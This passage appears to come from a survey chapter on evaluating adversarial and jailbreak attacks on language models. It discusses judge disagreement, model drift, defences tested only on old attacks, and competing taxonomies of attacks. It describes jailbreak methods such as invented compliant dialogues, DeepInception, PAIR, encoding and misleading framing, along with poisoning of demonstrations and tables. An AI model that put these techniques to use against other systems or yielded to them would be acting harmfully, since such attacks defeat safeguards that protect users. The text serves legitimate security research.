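Changing the description moved the success rate by 71 to 87 points. It also changed the ranking, since Vicuna-13B was the best assistant by two of the measures and third by the other. Hong and colleagues use the judge that saw only the reply for their main results. That seems reasonable, but they haven't yet compared any of the three measures with human labels.

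Whether a defence appears to work can depend on the judge. RPO, a defence that adds an optimised safety instruction to the prompt, raised the average attack success rate by 3.2 points according to the main judge. It made no clear difference according to the HarmBench judge. When measured by a simple check for the usual opening words of a refusal, the rate fell by 2.0 points.

In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues point out two further risks. An attack that fools the target may also fool the judge, which then records the attack as a failure. And a defence that filters replies with a model similar to the judge will score almost perfectly, because it blocks the replies the judge would have flagged, and the judge misses the harmful ones that get through.

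### Models that change

Companies update the models behind their APIs, often without saying so, and may add filters around them. Rando and colleagues argue that this makes it nearly impossible to reproduce results or compare methods fairly. Hong and colleagues therefore treat their results for commercial models as measurements from a certain date, not lasting properties of the models. They could repeat a test exactly only on models they ran themselves.

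Even a success rate for a named model version is little guide to how later versions will perform. In Xu, Hu and colleagues' tests, the LLM-Adaptive attack succeeded on 95% of requests to GPT-3.5, 5% to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and none to o1-mini. Release date doesn't fully explain these differences, because the attack also succeeded on 95% of requests to Qwen3-235B, which came out after the other three. All four models are now several generations old.

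The two reviews also rank the same attacks differently. On Llama-3-8B, Xu, Hu and colleagues measured success rates of 37% for PAIR and 23% for GPTFUZZER. Hong and colleagues measured 90% for GPTFUZZER on Llama-3.1-8B, the highest rate among the 16 black-box attacks they tested on that model. The studies differ in the model version, the requests, the judge and the attacks' settings, and nobody can now work out how much each contributed to the different results.

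Xu, Hu and colleagues examined 28 earlier surveys and benchmarks and found that 20 measured attacks by success rate alone. They propose adding other measures, including how consistently an attack works when repeated. Their consistency score, the standard deviation of the results over ten attempts, is useful only alongside the success rate, because it is zero both for an attack that always succeeds and for one that always fails.

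Researchers can make comparisons when they hold everything else in the set-up fixed. Hong and colleagues did this when they compared four assistants, so their results support the conclusion that the choice of assistant matters, at least for that attack and target. Attacks on ordinary tasks are easier to compare because the researcher needs no judge. Rando and colleagues recommend studying well-defined problems like these when the aim is scientific understanding.

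### Defences that have faced only old attacks

A researcher can easily test a defence with old attacks by sending the defended model prompts that worked on earlier models and counting the successes. But whoever built the defence could see those prompts, which were written by people who couldn't see the defence.

A developer might protect a film-review labeller with a spelling checker that rejects any prompt containing a misspelled word. The checker would block all of advICL's typos, so a test on a stored collection of them would show a success rate of zero. But advICL can also replace a word with a correctly spelled one, and an attacker who knew about the checker would use only that kind of edit. The test therefore wouldn't measure how often an attacker would still get a wrong label.

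As in red-teaming, an attack may fail only because the attacker used the wrong method, so a measured success rate is best read as a minimum. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted attacks to 12 recently published defences and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. They warn against ranking the defences by these figures, because they kept each defence's original tests, which differ.

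Xu, Hu and colleagues' results for defences need the same caution. The strongest of the five defences they tested, Hidden State Guard, looks for signs of an attack in a model's internal activity. It cut the success of 11 of the 13 attacks by more than 95% on both models they used. But none of those attacks was designed to keep the internal activity looking normal, and Xu, Hu and colleagues say such defences still need testing against attackers who try this.

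A mathematical guarantee, like the one for the voting defence against poisoned examples, avoids the problem because it covers every attack within a stated limit. Few defences of large language models have such a guarantee. Rando and colleagues explain that older research could limit an attacker to, say, small changes in an image's pixels and prove something about every such change, but a jailbreaker can write anything.

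### Four names for four kinds of thing

The four families raise a different problem of comparison, because their names don't answer the same question. "In-context" names the part of the prompt that the attacker changes. "Induced" names the way the attack misleads the model, "LLM-assisted" how the attacker produces the input, and "tabular" the kind of data. One attack can therefore belong to several families:

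| Attack | Changes the demonstrations? | Misleads by framing? | Uses another language model? | Edits a table? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented dialogues in which an assistant complies | Yes | Arguably | Not necessarily | No |
| CatAttack's question about whether the answer might be around 175 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| A falsely labelled copy of a table row | Yes | No | No | Yes |

The invented dialogues are hard to classify because they are demonstrations but also falsely present harmful replies as the model's own earlier behaviour. In the experiment with reckless financial advice, the same text had almost no effect when the prompt presented it as documents, so much of the effect there clearly came from the framing.

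A single attack could belong to all four families. For example, a model that labels table columns might be given a few labelled tables in its prompt as demonstrations. An attacker model could write a caption for one of them, falsely stating that everyone listed in these tables is a coach. This attack alters an example, misleads through framing, uses an attacker model and edits a table.

Some attacks belong to none of the four families. TextFooler swaps words in the review itself and uses no demonstrations, misleading premise, attacker model or table. Encoding a request in Base64 doesn't fit any of the families either.

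This overlap makes an average success rate for each family hard to interpret. If a study found that LLM-assisted attacks succeed more often than induced ones, CatAttack's misleading hint would count in both groups. Comparing assisted with unassisted attacks avoids this overlap, since each attack either uses an LLM or doesn't, but the result still depended on which methods were in each group.

### How published surveys divide the attacks

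No published survey appears to use exactly these four families, and surveys classify attacks by different criteria. *Large Language Model Adversarial Landscape* (2025) lists five earlier surveys and identifies five organising principles: the risk, the stage of the model's life, the kind of input, the technique and the part of the system under attack. This is a simplification, because it lists Shayegani and colleagues under kind of input, although they also record the attacker's access, the type of attack and its goal.

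Yi, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models*, divide black-box jailbreaks into three types. In template completion, the attacker puts the request into a prepared scenario, context or piece of code. In prompt rewriting, the attacker translates or encodes the request. In LLM-based generation, another model writes or improves the prompt. Invented dialogues and nested stories both fit under template completion, so this scheme merges most of the in-context and induced families. Yi and colleagues also classify attacks that use logits as white-box, so advICL and the entity swap wouldn't count as black-box attacks under their scheme.

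*A Systematic Survey on Black-Box Attacks in Large Language Models* (Du, Xue and colleagues, 2025) similarly divides attacks into manipulation of scenario and context, transformation and evasion, and automated and optimised generation.

Xu, Hu and colleagues use seven types:

- Logprob attacks follow scores or other signals from inside the model.
- Shuffle attacks make small changes to the surface of the text, such as reordering it.
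- LLM-based attacks have another model write and refine the prompt.
- Multi-round attacks spread the request over a conversation.
- Flaw-based attacks use a particular weakness, such as poor handling of some languages.
- Strategy-based attacks rely on a persuasive or procedural framing that a person designed.
- Template-based attacks start from complete prompts and vary them.

Each attack gets one type, according to its dominant mechanism. This keeps the groups separate, which makes counting easier, but deciding which mechanism is dominant takes judgment. For example, DeepInception appears with the multi-round attacks, although its stories could equally count as a strategy.

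Hong and colleagues instead give each attack every label that applies. They keep one list for what attackers do and another for the weaknesses they exploit. The first list includes help from another language model, and the second includes role play, fictional scenarios and misuse of in-context learning. An attack can therefore be both "LLM-assisted" and "in-context". For example, an attack that uses an attacker model to search for misleading demonstrations gets a label from each list.

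Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026) present the largest classification scheme in *Talk is (Not) Cheap*. They used a language model to extract attacks from 932 papers, merged about 6,400 mentions into 2,521 distinct attacks, and sorted these into a tree with 507 end points, or leaves. Of the leaves, 430 are types of attack and 77 are methods for generating attacks, such as PAIR and GCG. The methods have their own branch because they describe how somebody finds an attack rather than what the attack does.

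The same separation would solve part of the problem with the four families, by taking "LLM-assisted" out of the list and asking about it separately. A finer scheme would still leave some difficulties. The researchers added 106 of the leaves by reasoning about possible threats, and no paper in the collection contained an attack for them. Sixty other leaves each hold ten or more different techniques. People checked 200 of the model's classifications and found that 92% were right.

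Papers also use different names for the same attack. Iyer and colleagues found GCG under 29 names in 376 papers, so a reader who counts names would greatly overestimate the number of attacks.

They also sorted the attacks by target and technique into a grid of 24 cells and checked which ones the standard tests cover. HarmBench covers only attempts to get past safety training, while InjecAgent and AgentDojo cover only instructions hidden in material that an agent reads. Together the three cover at most six cells and have none in common, so a low success rate on HarmBench doesn't show how a model would do on the other two.

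Here is where four attacks from this reference would go. Where a survey doesn't list an attack, the table follows its definitions.

| Scheme | Invented dialogues | DeepInception | PAIR | Entity swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four families | In-context, arguably induced | Induced | LLM-assisted | Tabular |
| Yi and colleagues | Template completion | Template completion | LLM-based generation | No place |
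| Du and colleagues | Scenario and context | Scenario and context | Automated generation | No place |
| Xu, Hu and colleagues | No type of their own | Multi-round | LLM-based | No place |
| Iyer and colleagues | Jailbreaking | Jailbreaking | Attack generation | No place |

The last column is empty below the first row because these surveys mainly cover jailbreaks and other security breaches, and mislabelling a column of athletes is not a security breach. Attacks on tables have a separate literature, which was scattered until Dyrmishi and colleagues reviewed it.

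### What the four-way grouping is still good for

The four families are more useful as overlapping labels than as exclusive categories. Studying jailbreaks and table edits together shows connections that separate surveys miss. For example, a falsely labelled loan record and a falsely labelled film review both mislead a model through its demonstrations, and in both cases the operator can check who supplied the example.

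The labels also help a developer decide what to protect, because each concerns a different part of an application. If the prompt includes demonstrations, the developer needs to know who can edit them. To catch misleading framing, the developer needs to check the reply together with the request. Attacker models matter most where an account can send many queries and nobody reviews them as a series. For tables, the developer has to work out which edits leave the correct answer unchanged, then test whether the model's answer also stays the same.

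An attack that belongs to two families may need two of these defences. Restricting who can edit the labelled rows would keep a false copy out of a loan table, but it would not stop an applicant from altering the application itself.
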